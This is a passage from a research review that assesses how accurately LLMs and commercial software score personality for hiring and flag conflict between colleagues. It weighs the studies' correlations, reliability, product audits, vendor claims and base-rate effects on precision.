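LLMs have since made special training less necessary. Without it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched or beat the smaller, specially trained model on the mock interviews by Zhang and colleagues.

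Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, looked for a way to use ratings from one set of interview questions to score answers to another. For each applicant, their system retrieved five people from the other data set, with human ratings of their personality, as examples for three small LLMs. This reduced the average squared error by 44% in one data set and 17% in the other, compared with giving the same models no examples. When none of the models had examples, GPT-5 did worse than the three small ones.

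Software can have a smaller error without ranking applicants better. A model also learns from examples which scores human raters usually give, and giving every applicant the average rating might produce a fairly small error. In Zhang's data, the observers' conscientiousness ratings had a standard deviation of 0.42, so giving everyone the average would produce a squared error of 0.18. Shan's system reached 0.16 for conscientiousness in one of its data sets. If the ratings there varied about as much as in Zhang's, the system did only slightly better than giving everyone the average. Correlations would have settled the question, but Shan and colleagues report errors instead.

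### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that report correlations with people's own answers.

| Study | Material | Method | Correlation with self-reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 conversations designed to bring out traits | One LLM, no training | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Daily video diaries | Average of six LLMs, no training | 0.32 to 0.61 (symptoms, not the Big Five) |
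| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook posts | Average of two LLMs, no training | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Interviews about stressful experiences | Four LLMs, no training | 0.25 at most |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | The same interviews | Fine-tuned LLM, better of two runs | -0.14 to 0.72 |

The kind of text seems to matter most for untrained models. People who describe how they acted and felt, or who answer questions designed to bring out a trait, give a model more evidence of their personality than people who post holiday news. This fits the experiment by Chawota and colleagues, the only one here that compared different prompts. Job interview answers probably fall in between. Matšenas and colleagues cite a model that was trained on more than three million job interview transcripts and predicted the six HEXACO traits with an average correlation of 0.37.

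The diaries contained fewer words than Zhu's interviews but covered about 15 different days, which may be one reason why they worked better.

Unreliable questionnaires also lower the correlations. Marengo's participants answered only two questions per trait, and the reliability of their answers ranged from 0.70 for extraversion down to 0.32 for agreeableness. Even a perfect machine score could not have correlated above 0.57 with that agreeableness scale. After correction for this error, the correlations range from 0.25 for neuroticism to 0.48 for openness, so poor questionnaires explain only part of the weak results. They can't explain those of the résumé study, where every scale had a reliability above 0.70.

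None of these studies used ordinary work email or chat, which is what monitoring software reads. The Facebook study comes closest, but people post there by choice and largely about themselves. Work messages are often short, deal with a task, and follow a team's habits or a manager's wishes. An AI assistant may have written some of them. Work messages are therefore likely to carry less information about personality than diaries do, and figures from diaries or interviews may not apply to them. Measuring accuracy on work messages would require testing on messages from people who have also filled in a good questionnaire.

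### Whether scores keep the five traits apart

A machine's conscientiousness score should correlate more strongly with the questionnaire's conscientiousness scale than with its other four scales, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. If the software has only learned to recognise people who make a good impression, scores on all the desirable traits will rise together, and a five-trait profile will contain little more information than a single rating of general impression.

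Chawota and colleagues found evidence that their scores distinguished between personality traits, and Hickman and colleagues found the same for their models trained on interviewers' ratings. In Ringwald's diary study, the LLMs' score for each kind of problem correlated most strongly with people's own reports of that kind of problem.

But Ringwald's results give reason for caution about predicting conflict. One of the five problems was antagonism, a hostile or callous way of treating others and roughly the opposite of agreeableness. For most of the problems, LLM scores and self-reports had similar relations to other measures, such as relationship difficulties, but they differed for antagonism and for anankastia, a rigid kind of perfectionism. The LLM scores may reflect something that people don't admit about themselves, or they may measure something else. Either way, an LLM's antagonism score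 can't simply replace the questionnaire score used in research on workplace deviance.

In Matšenas's small study, the chatbot's conscientiousness scores resembled its extraversion scores more than the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores. This may be because people who talk readily about what they got done in a week seem both organised and outgoing. The problem was cruder in the résumé study, where one model rated every student high on conscientiousness and low on neuroticism.

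### Tests of products in use

Academic studies show what researchers can achieve with their own software. Products may do better or worse, and outsiders have tested few of them.

In the most thorough public test, a 2022 audit, Alene Rhea, Julia Stoyanovich and colleagues examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict personality from résumés and social media profiles. They gave the products different versions of the same information and compared the scores. According to Koizumi and colleagues' summary, changes that should not matter, such as a different résumé template, affected the results. Crystal often gave different scores for the same résumé depending on whether it received a PDF or plain text.

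The audit tested whether the scores were consistent, not whether they were accurate, but inconsistency alone is a serious fault. If the file format can change a person's score, two equally suitable applicants may get different results because they saved their résumés in different formats.

In 2021 reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested software from the Munich company Retorio that scored the Big Five personality traits from short videos. They found that wearing glasses or a headscarf changed a person's scores, as did having a bookshelf in the background. Retorio replied that such things also play a part in ordinary job interviews. That is true, and software that learns from observers' impressions would be expected to show the same effects. But a bookshelf in the background is not part of a person's personality, and applicants who know about the effect can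 add one to change their scores.

Both tests are several years old, and vendors may have changed their products since. More recent outside tests of trait-scoring products are hard to find. Privacy International's test of Manatal and Talenteria did not cover personality scores, and Koizumi's study used general-purpose models rather than a hiring product. Koizumi's study included a similar test, in which another model rewrote each résumé to suit a job advertisement. The rewriting changed the same student's extraversion rating in 31% to 39% of cases, depending on the model.

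### Consistency and the limit it sets on prediction

If a score's reliability is 0.50, its predictive validity can be at most 0.71, the square root of 0.50. The reliability of a machine score means different things depending on what researchers repeat.

| What the researchers compared | Agreement | Highest possible predictive validity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same interview scored three times by one model (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
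| The same video interviews scored by three models (Shan and colleagues) | 0.27 to 0.83 | 0.52 to 0.91 |
| Two halves of the diary data (Ringwald and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Posts from two consecutive years (Marengo and colleagues) | 0.44 to 0.60 | 0.66 to 0.77 |

The figures in the top row look best but are the least useful to an employer. Zhu's team gave GPT-4.1 mini the same transcripts of 50 people three times, changing only the order of the parts, and the conscientiousness scores were identical or nearly so. This measures only how consistent the model is with itself. In the full sample, its scores correlated at only 0.25 with what people said about themselves. A vendor's test has the same limitation if it runs one recording through the software twice and reports that the scores agree.

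A trait is supposed to last, so its scores should be compared across different occasions. Marengo and colleagues did this by scoring each year of posts separately. The correlation between the two years was lowest for conscientiousness, the trait employers tend to care about most, at 0.44. Some of these young users may really have changed, which would make the scores slightly more reliable than they look. Combining both years should raise the reliability to about 0.61 and the limit on the scores' correlation with any other measure to 0.78, but a single job interview provides no second score to average.

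These limits are well above the validity that personality measures reach in practice, so low reliability alone does not explain weak predictions. Low reliability is a bigger problem when someone uses the score to judge one person, as with the least reliable scales of Aon's ADEPT-15. An employer can check a product's reliability by asking the vendor to score the same people from two interviews held some weeks apart with different questions.

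## Whether machine scores predict behaviour at work

Very few researchers have tested directly whether people with high machine scores go on to work better. Agreement between machine scores and questionnaires is indirect evidence, and questionnaires themselves predict performance only modestly. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025) reviewed the research on machine learning in hiring, nearly 20 studies since 2016, and found that software's personality scores can match questionnaires, but that nobody had yet shown that they predict job performance.

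### Why so few studies run the test

Testing whether the scores predict behaviour at work is slow, and studies lose participants at every stage. Researchers need an employer who will hire without looking at the scores. They then wait months for supervisors' ratings, and some new hires leave in the meantime. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, a study needs about 194 people with both a score and a rating. For a correlation of 0.10, it needs about 780.

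Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, came close to the right design but had far too few people. They trained software on interviewers' ratings from low-stakes interviews, then used it to score real applicants' interviews. Among 107 applicants, the scores were closer to the interviewers' ratings than to the applicants' own ratings or those of their referees. The researchers could compare the scores with supervisors' later ratings of work for only 25 people. Those correlations were weak to moderate, and none was statistically significant.

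With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.20, which would be respectable for a personality measure, a study of this size would fail to detect it about five times in six. An observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value from -0.11 to 0.62, so an employer couldn't tell from it whether the software is useless or better than a good questionnaire.

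Stevenor and colleagues also found large correlations between the number of words an applicant spoke and every trait score except emotional stability. Talkative people may well impress interviewers, but if the scores mostly reflect how much someone talks, they are a poor measure of several separate traits.

### Chatbot interviews

Scores from Dukanovic and Krpan's chatbot did not significantly predict what the researchers call real-world outcomes. The chatbot asked 15 open questions, one for each of three aspects of every Big Five trait, and a version of GPT-4 scored the answers. Of the 159 participants, 45 were candidates for two jobs at a bank and 114 were not applying for a job.

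Those outcomes were education level and whether participants held a management or executive job. Participants had their degrees and jobs before they talked to the chatbot, so the study tested whether the scores correlate with past achievement, not whether they predict later achievement. All 38 managers and executives were in the group that was not applying for a job, so the seniority result comes from people who had no reason to impress anyone. Another 105 people answered the survey but never finished the chatbot interview. If they were less conscientious than those who did, the sample varied less in conscientiousness, the trait that matters most.

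The questionnaire did only slightly better. Its conscientiousness score was related to education, but neither it nor the chatbot predicted who held a senior job. Adding all five chatbot scores to the questionnaire did not improve predictions of seniority (p = 0.96). Dukanovic and Krpan put "lower predictive validity" in their title, but the evidence for a difference between the two methods is weak.

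Sapia, which sells chat-based interviews, says in *New Research Proves the Value of AI Hiring* that this study confirmed traditional psychometric tests are "no longer the gold standard for hiring". The study did find less self-flattery in the chatbot's scores, as Sapia reports. But it did not find that the chatbot picks better employees, and the only significant link to an outcome was for the traditional test.

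In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues used questions closer to a real job interview. Their chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults to describe how they had behaved in 15 situations, three for each trait. The researchers scored the typed answers with an LLM given only instructions and a rating guide, and separately with a smaller model trained on human ratings. They tested whether either score improved a forecast that already used a questionnaire.

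The machine scores improved forecasts of helpful behaviour beyond one's own duties, such as showing new colleagues around, in seven of 20 comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. In those seven, they explained an extra 4% to 10% of the differences between people, and the gains were most consistent for agreeableness. For job performance, they improved the forecast in none of the 20 comparisons.

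Both results rely on self-reports. Participants reported how often they helped others and rated their own performance with statements such as "I am very competent at what I do." Someone who tells a chatbot about helping a colleague will probably also report helping colleagues on the questionnaire, so part of the added value may come from recording the same claim twice. The lack of a link with performance is equally hard to interpret, because confident workers may rate themselves highly even if they are not competent.

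The study that Sylvara and colleagues adapted shows that the idea is reasonable. In a simulated selection interview, trained human interviewers rated the personality of 203 working adults in Switzerland, and their ratings improved prediction beyond a questionnaire and a verbal ability test. Software may be able to do the same job as those interviewers, but it had far fewer words to judge from. Interviewees spoke an average of 166 words per question in the Swiss study, compared with 48 typed words with the chatbot.

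### Models trained on performance itself

Some software skips personality altogether. Its makers train it on the work records of past hires, so that it learns which answers or career histories go with good ratings or with staying in the job. Campion lists examples that predict turnover among schoolteachers from their work history, and both turnover and performance among warehouse workers from their answers to assessments. The review puts the accuracy of such tools at about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after it, similar to tests of mental ability. (The corrected figure looks generous, since the usual correction for error in supervisors' ratings raises 0.20 only to 0.26.)

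A model that predicts job performance directly from an interview has an advantage in principle over one that scores personality traits. It can use the whole interview, including what the applicant knows about the job, while a trait model reduces the interview to five numbers. But a direct model needs performance data on many people in the same kind of job, and it learns supervisors' preferences, including their prejudices. Software that scores traits is easier to sell to a small employer because it needs no data from that employer. Nobody appears to have published a test of both kinds of model on the same applicants.

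Tools that score job-related skills fall between the two. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* (2024) reports on software built to work across jobs and organisations, whose scores agreed with human ratings at 0.66 on average. Researchers at the vendor, HireVue, co-wrote it. Unlike most studies of interview software, it used real applicants to build the models and employers' own performance measures to test them. According to Campion, the scores predicted supervisors' ratings of call centre and maintenance staff. This evidence is much better than any for machine trait scores, but it concerns a different product. Campion's favourable verdict on machine learning in hiring rests on studies like these, so vendors of trait scores can't cite it as support for their own products.

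190 Research Blog's *Improving AI Hiring* summarises a field experiment that tested a whole hiring system, in which an algorithm chose staff using measures from behavioural economics and psychology. The algorithm was marginally more efficient than managers. Among people still employed when the firm decided on bonuses, those the algorithm had picked were significantly more likely to get one.

A bonus rate that counts only the people who stayed can mislead. Suppose the algorithm and the managers each hire 100 people. If 50 of the algorithm's hires stay and 30 of those earn a bonus, its rate is 60%. If 70 of the managers' hires stay and 35 of those earn a bonus, their rate is 50%, although they found more good workers. These numbers are invented, and the real experiment may have had no such imbalance, but an employer should ask for the rate among everyone hired.

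*Chatbot Interviewers Fill More Jobs* reports a study by researchers at the University of Chicago and Erasmus University Rotterdam, who found that AI-led interviews for customer service jobs increased job offers, acceptances and the retention of new staff. The study compared who conducted the interviews, so the gains may come from a consistent interviewer getting more useful answers from applicants, whether or not any software scores their personality.

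### The Photo Big 5

In the largest study linking machine trait scores to careers, Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue used an existing algorithm to score the Big Five personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had graduated from leading US business schools between 2000 and 2023. They called these scores the "Photo Big 5". The algorithm's developers had trained it on volunteers' photographs and questionnaire answers. In their own test, its scores correlated with questionnaire answers at 0.14 to 0.36.

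For each gender, Guenzel and colleagues found the combination of photo scores associated with higher pay in the first job after graduation. They ranked everyone by that combination and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The controls included race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photograph such as glasses, blur and smiling.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
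| Pay gap between top and bottom fifth, adjusted for graduation year only | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Same gap with all controls | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Same gap with all controls and occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Gap between Black and white graduates, all controls | 3.5% | 7.3% |

The researchers emphasize that their gaps are similar in size to the racial gaps, or to the effect of attending a school ranked about ten places higher. That comparison makes the photo scores look stronger than they are, because it compares a gap between the top and bottom fifths of one scale with a gap between the averages of two groups. On a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are 2.8 standard deviations apart. Given how widely pay varies in this sample, a gap of 8.4% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06, and 11.8% to about 0.08. At those correlations, about 52 of every 100 men in the upper half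 on the photo score would be in the upper half for pay. With all the controls, both correlations fall to about 0.03.

Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but reply that the same is true of school rank, which employers use all the time. This is a fair point about research on pay, where no single factor explains much, but it is less helpful to an employer who has to choose between two people.

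The researchers also studied 1,374 students at several top schools, for whom they had grades and test scores. The gap in pay was far larger in this group, at about 22% for men and 16% for women, but that analysis covered only 883 men and 217 women. The researchers chose the mix of five photo scores that best predicted pay, then measured the gap on the same people. With only 217 women, this procedure would typically produce a gap of about 16% even if the photo scores had nothing to do with pay.

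### Whether the photo scores measure personality

The workforce data company Revelio Labs estimated the pay figures from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, not from payslips. Two graduates in the same post with the same experience would therefore get the same figure, even if one earned far more for better work. So the study can show that certain faces are more common in certain kinds of jobs, but it can't show that people with those faces do the jobs better.

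The findings on how long people stayed in their first job don't have this problem, because they come from dates on LinkedIn profiles. With all controls, time in the first job differed between the top and bottom fifths by 20% for men and 37% for women, the strongest result in the study. An employer might care more about how long people stay than about their pay, but staying may reflect how an employer treats someone as much as that person's character.

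Oddly, men whose photos score higher on conscientiousness score lower on agreeableness (r = -0.30), while women's scores on the two traits rise together (r = 0.51). The algorithm uses separate networks for men and women, which probably learned different things. In survey research, conscientious students do better academically, but in the top-school sample, photo conscientiousness correlated with grades at between -0.09 and 0.09. Guenzel and colleagues see the weak correlation with grades and test scores as a strength, because it means that the photo adds new information. The correlation would also be weak if the photo score barely measured conscientiousness, although grades vary less among students whom a top school has already selected, which could weaken it too.

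The researchers collected the LinkedIn data in 2023, and many of the photographs also date from years after the person's first job. People with well-paid careers could therefore have looked better in their photographs because they could afford better clothes and a better photographer. The controls for photo quality and apparent age partly address this problem. For 273 people, the researchers also compared the LinkedIn picture with one from a school directory, taken eight years earlier on average. The two sets of scores were clearly related, so the algorithm picks up something fairly stable about a face.

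Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary* describes possible reasons why a stable feature of a face would go with a better career. Some are biological, through genes and hormones, and one is social, through how other people perceive the face. The social link is enough to produce the findings even if personality does not differ. If recruiters think certain faces look reliable, people with those faces get better offers, and a score that picks up the same features will correlate with pay. An employer who screens by the score would repeat the recruiters' preference and could cite the correlation as proof that the score works.

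The 2026 version of the paper adds that people sort into occupations that value the traits inferred from their photos, and earn more when their traits and occupation match. Guenzel and colleagues attribute this to personality, but it would also happen if employers steered people who look outgoing into sales. Controlling for attractiveness removes only one kind of reaction to a face, since someone can look trustworthy or dominant without being attractive. To separate the explanations, researchers would need outcomes that nobody's reaction to the face could influence, such as error rates or the quality of work graded by strangers who don't know who did it.

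Generative AI can react to faces as people do. Yonemitsu and Imano (2026), in *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect In Judging the Personality*, found that it consistently rated attractive faces higher on intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability. This finding applies to a recruiter who shows a chatbot an applicant's picture, but not directly to the Photo Big 5 algorithm, because that algorithm learned from questionnaires instead of impressions.

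Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* groups the work with widely criticised attempts to read sexuality or criminality from faces. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, the 2020 paper behind the algorithm is one of about two dozen that critics have cited as "ML-laundered" science. An academic critique, whose abstract Barnold Law (2024) reposted, uses that phrase for baseless ideas that return to the scientific literature through machine learning, such as physiognomy, the reading of character from faces. This criticism doesn't account for the correlation found in 97,000 people, but that correlation is small, has several possible causes, and falls far short of showing that a photograph reveals how someone will work.

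The researchers write that they do not advocate using the method to screen applicants, and they call it statistical discrimination in its most basic form. In their 2025 abstract, they nonetheless described the method as suitable for wide adoption in hiring. They removed that description from the 2026 abstract but kept the ethical warning.

### What a machine score adds to existing methods

Most employers already interview applicants. For them, the useful figure is how much a machine score improves a forecast that includes the interview. If a is the validity of the interview, b that of the machine score and c the correlation between the two, the validity of the best combination is

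R = √((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

The table applies this to a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and a machine score with a validity of 0.20, a generous figure for a trait score. With the interview alone, 64 of every 100 high scorers are in the upper half for performance.

| Correlation between interview rating and machine score | Validity of the combination | High scorers who prove above-median performers |
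| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.47 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 64% |

The machine score adds no predictive power to the interview when its validity equals the interview's validity multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. Software trained to reproduce interviewers' ratings is likely to come close to this. It may still be worth buying as a cheaper replacement for an interviewer, but an employer who keeps the human interview would save nothing.

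Machine scores have slightly better prospects of improving on a questionnaire's predictions. If a machine score with a validity of 0.20 correlates at 0.46 with a conscientiousness questionnaire whose validity is 0.21, combining them gives a validity of 0.24. If the machine score's validity is only the 0.10 that comes from what it shares with the questionnaire, the gain is practically zero. Sylvara's results for helpful behaviour suggest that interview answers may contain predictive information the questionnaire misses, but Dukanovic and Krpan did not find any.

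### Evidence that would justify use in hiring

A convincing study would score real applicants with the same version of the software that the employer plans to use, and hide the scores from the people who hire and supervise them. It would fix the scoring rule before anyone saw the outcomes, and report results for everyone hired, including those who left. About 200 hires in one type of job would be enough to detect a validity of 0.20. Detecting the gain from 0.42 to 0.43 in the table's middle row would take roughly 1,100, and few employers hire that many people for one job. Vendors hold the scores and could reach that number by pooling data from several clients.

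Employers who lack such data sometimes rely on content validity, which means showing that a test covers what the job requires. This approach suits a typing test for a typist, or software that marks a simulated customer call. It is a poor defence for a trait score, because under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures it is not appropriate for tests meant to measure traits such as personality.

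If tests show that a product gives consistent scores or agrees with trained interviewers, an employer can say so, but it needs evidence on later performance to claim that the product finds better workers. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* reports the researchers' advice to proceed cautiously because the findings are mixed. When a vendor calls a trait score "validated", a buyer should ask which outcome the vendor compared it with, how many people were in the study, and whether they were applicants for a similar job.

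## How accurately software detects conflict between colleagues

Conflict flags are easier to verify than personality scores because a reader can check them against the messages, while there is no record of a person's true agreeableness to check a score against. But hostile messages are rare at work, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

### What vendors sell and what they publish

The newest products use large language models. Global Relay's *Accurately identify genuine risks* describes a model that analyses each message in full, with or without a list of suspicious words, and looks for attempts to avoid surveillance. Smarsh says its software finds subtle misconduct that word lists miss.

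According to TechSpot's *Real-time, AI monitoring at work*, the main product of another vendor, Aware, tracks the sentiment and "toxicity" of staff conversations without names, though employers can add tags for job role, age or gender. A second tool lets chosen people, such as HR staff or senior leaders, identify individuals in cases of threats, bullying or harassment. Aware's typical customer has about 30,000 employees, according to CNBC's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*.

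Buyers need to know the recall and precision of such tools, but vendors tend to advertise how much reading the tools save. Smarsh's *intelligent agent datasheet* claims a 77% cut in workload with less than 2% of risk signals lost. In March 2026 Smarsh launched a version for smaller firms that it says reduces alerts by up to 60%. Global Relay's *Communication Surveillance* promises fewer false alerts and says the company documents how it tests its models.

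None of these figures is an error rate. Suppose a customer's older system raised 10,000 alerts, of which 100 were genuine. A filter that removed 77% of the alerts and lost 2% of the genuine ones would leave 2,300 alerts, 98 of them genuine, so about 96% would still be false. If 1,000 of the original alerts had been genuine, about 57% of the remaining alerts would be false. The datasheet's figures fit both cases. They also seem to cover only alerts that an older system had already raised, so they would leave out any bullying that system missed.

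Vendors can measure more than this. Behavox (2024), which monitors staff communications for market abuse and other misconduct, compared recall and precision in a paper for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of derivatives markets. An employer worried about bullying would need separate figures for it, because people rigging a trade use different language from people insulting a colleague. Christopher To, the Rutgers academic whom Dunham interviewed, advises HR departments to ask vendors for false positive and false negative rates, preferably independently verified, and to check them for each protected group.

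### What Google's code-review logs could detect

The most informative workplace study comes from Google, where a colleague must review and accept new code before its author can add it. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review*, studied "pushback", meaning conflict that seems unnecessary to someone while a reviewer is holding up their change. They first interviewed 14 developers about what happens in such cases. From these accounts they derived three measures that the company could calculate from its logs without reading a single comment:

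- the number of rounds of comments
- the time reviewers actively spent on the review
- the time the author actively spent on the change between requesting the review and adding the code

The researchers flagged a code review if it took at least nine rounds of comments, 48 minutes of reviewing or 112 minutes of the author's time, each of which put it in roughly the top 10% on that measure. They then surveyed developers to find out which reviews had felt bad. Of the 2,500 people they invited, 1,317 completed the first part, and 606 authors rated a review of their own code. After weighting the answers to represent ordinary reviews, they estimated that 2% of authors had experienced interpersonal conflict and 3% had been frustrated.

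The flags caught every reported case of interpersonal conflict (100% recall), but only 10% of the reviews they flagged had a reported conflict (10% precision). Precision was 6% to 11% for the other four feelings in the survey, such as frustration or a sense that the reviewer had demanded too much. Recall was 87% for negative feelings about submitting similar changes in future and at least 93% for the rest. Even when all three measures flagged a review, only 22% of authors reported conflict.

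The perfect recall for conflict is uncertain because it is based on few unflagged reviews. The researchers deliberately oversampled flagged reviews, so only 250 of the 1,250 they selected had no flag. If response rates were the same for both groups, about 120 responses concerned unflagged reviews, and none of them reported conflict. With a sample that small, the true rate of conflict in unflagged reviews could be as high as 2.5%. Because most reviews have no flag, the measures could be missing about as many conflicts as they catch.

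Egelman and colleagues expect lower recall and higher precision in everyday use, but a rough calculation suggests that precision would stay low. If each of the three measures flags 10% of reviews, together they flag between 10% and 30%. If 2% of reviews involve conflict and the measures catch them all, between 7% and 20% of the flagged reviews would involve conflict.

The false flags followed a pattern. Several people whose work went through flagged reviews praised their reviewers, and one wrote that they had enjoyed learning from the reviewer. Reviews that took both sides a long time but needed few rounds were no more likely to cause bad feelings than unflagged ones. A tool that measured only time spent would therefore flag people who mentor others carefully.

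Egelman and colleagues wrote that nobody should use their measures to report reviews to management or HR. They suggested a bot that tells the people involved when their review is unusually long and proposes talking in person or bringing in another expert. They also thought the measures could help compare groups, for instance to test whether hiding authors' names reduces conflict.

### Why rare conflict produces false flags

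The Google flags had low precision largely because conflict was rare. For example, if 1% of 10,000 message threads are hostile, a detector that classifies 90% of both hostile and harmless threads correctly will flag 90 of the 100 hostile threads and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are right, a precision of 8%.

The general formula, where b is the base rate and f is the share of harmless threads that the detector flags, is

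precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is small, precision depends far more on f, the share of harmless threads flagged, than on recall. In the example, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 8% to 9%, while reducing f from 10% to 1% would increase precision to 48%.

A detector with a precision of 8% can still be useful for finding cases. Someone who reads only the 1,080 flagged threads finds 90 of the 100 hostile ones with about a ninth of the reading. One paper recommends using software this way, to choose which cases people look at first. But 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, so an employer who acted on them without reading the threads would mostly accuse innocent people.

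A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two such detectors erred independently and the employer kept only the threads both flagged, 81 hostile and 99 harmless threads would remain, a precision of 45%. But language models may well make the same mistakes, as the two that Marengo and colleagues tried on Facebook posts seem to have done.

Large employers get many false alarms even from an excellent detector. If 30,000 employees each send 20 messages a day, they produce 600,000 messages. Software that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 would raise about 600 false alarms every day.

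The base rate also depends on whether the employer counts bad relationships or hostile messages. In a Harris Poll that Dunham cites, six in ten of more than 1,300 US workers said they had a toxic boss. Bad relationships can be common while hostile messages are rare, because bullies also send many ordinary messages.

### Detectors outside their original setting

Researchers seldom test text detectors at realistic base rates, because they would have to read many harmless threads to find a few hostile ones. Instead, they deliberately collect hostile examples, which makes precision look higher than it would be at work.

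Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review*, tested two detectors outside the settings they were designed for. One used Google's log measures. The other analyzed text and had been built for discussions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. It combined toxicity scores from Perspective, a general-purpose Google tool, with signs of politeness and a measure of positive or negative tone.

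Researchers judged which GitHub threads were toxic, drawing candidates from threads that moderators had locked as "too heated" and threads containing words such as "attitude". Developers labeled pushback by answering a survey about specific reviews. Hostile threads made up 33% to 38% of each data set.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that guessed at random would get a score equal to the share of hostile threads in the data.

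| Detector | What it had to find | Score | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Toxic GitHub fault discussions (original setting) | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Text | Toxic GitHub code reviews | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text | Pushback in Google code reviews | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Text | Pushback in GitHub code reviews | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Logs | Pushback in Google code reviews (original setting) | 0.69 | 0.38 |
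| Logs | Pushback in GitHub code reviews | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Outside Google, the log measures were only slightly better than guessing, even though Qiu and colleagues had retrained the detector on the new data. One reason is that GitHub's public records don't show how long people actively work on a review, so the researchers had to use total elapsed time. Within Google, the text detector worked better than the log measures, and combining the two was no better than using the text alone. But the text detector was also close to guessing on pushback in GitHub reviews, so a good result in one organisation does not guarantee the same in another.

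Differences in vocabulary also cause errors. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) tested five detectors on 6,533 code-review comments and 4,120 chat messages between developers, and found none good enough for practical use. They misread words such as "execute", which are often abusive elsewhere but harmless in software work. Most pairs of detectors also disagreed significantly.

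Training a detector on messages from the same kind of work greatly improves its accuracy. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of this research, reports that ToxiCR, a tool for code-review comments, reached a precision of 0.91 (91% of the comments it flagged were toxic) and a recall of 0.87 (it caught 87% of the toxic comments). These figures imply that about 19% of the test comments were toxic and that ToxiCR wrongly flagged only about 2% of the others. If only 1% of comments were toxic, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 29%. An employer in another industry would need labelled messages from its own field to get a comparable result.

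### Newer detectors and their test data

Chen and Yu (2025), in *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, compared 12 language models with their own graph model, which links comments with similar wording and judges each one partly by its neighbours. The comments came from Wikipedia discussion pages, and each comment's label was the majority judgment of about ten crowdworkers. Personal attacks made up 13.5% of the full data, but the researchers rebalanced it so that roughly half the comments were uncivil.

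The graph model was the best at ranking comments by likelihood of being an attack, but the paper's title overstates the model's advantage. Several language models classified personal attacks slightly more accurately. The models also compare differently when attacks are rare. Amazon's Nova Lite did worst in the test because it found only 61% of the attacks, but it wrongly flagged only about 4% of civil comments, against 11% for the graph model. If 1% of comments were attacks, about 14% of Nova Lite's flags would be right, compared with 7% of the graph model's. An employer who picks the product with the best overall score on balanced data may therefore buy one that wastes more staff time on false alarms.

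In *Detoxifying Toxic Communication*, Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a system for workplace chat that detects hostile messages and rewrites them politely. Their examples are realistic office messages, such as "Did you even read the requirements?" But they trained and tested the detector on tweets that earlier researchers had collected by searching for words on a hate speech list. At least three crowdworkers had judged each tweet, and more than 80% were hateful or offensive.

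The detector reached an F1 score of 0.979, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. A program that called every tweet toxic would score about 0.90 on these data. The detector was clearly better than that, but it still wrongly flagged roughly a tenth of the harmless tweets. Nobody has yet tried it in an organisation, and a polite, sarcastic email is quite unlike a tweet full of slurs.

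Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub*, tried to forecast which civil discussions would turn toxic. In one prompt they asked the language model Llama 3.1 to summarise how a discussion's tone was developing, and in a second they asked it how likely the discussion was to turn toxic. GPT-4o had identified the toxic comments in the test data, and two of the researchers checked its choices. Llama correctly flagged 83 of the 127 discussions that turned toxic and wrongly flagged 26 of the 696 that did not.

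Those 127 discussions all contained an uncivil remark before the first toxic comment. Another 75 toxic discussions had no earlier uncivil remark, which left little basis for a forecast. If all 75 counted as missed, recall would fall from 65% to 41%. To estimate how common toxicity was, the researchers also sampled 723 ordinary threads from the same projects and found that 27 (3.7%) were toxic. At that rate, the model's precision would be about 40%, compared with 76% in the test.

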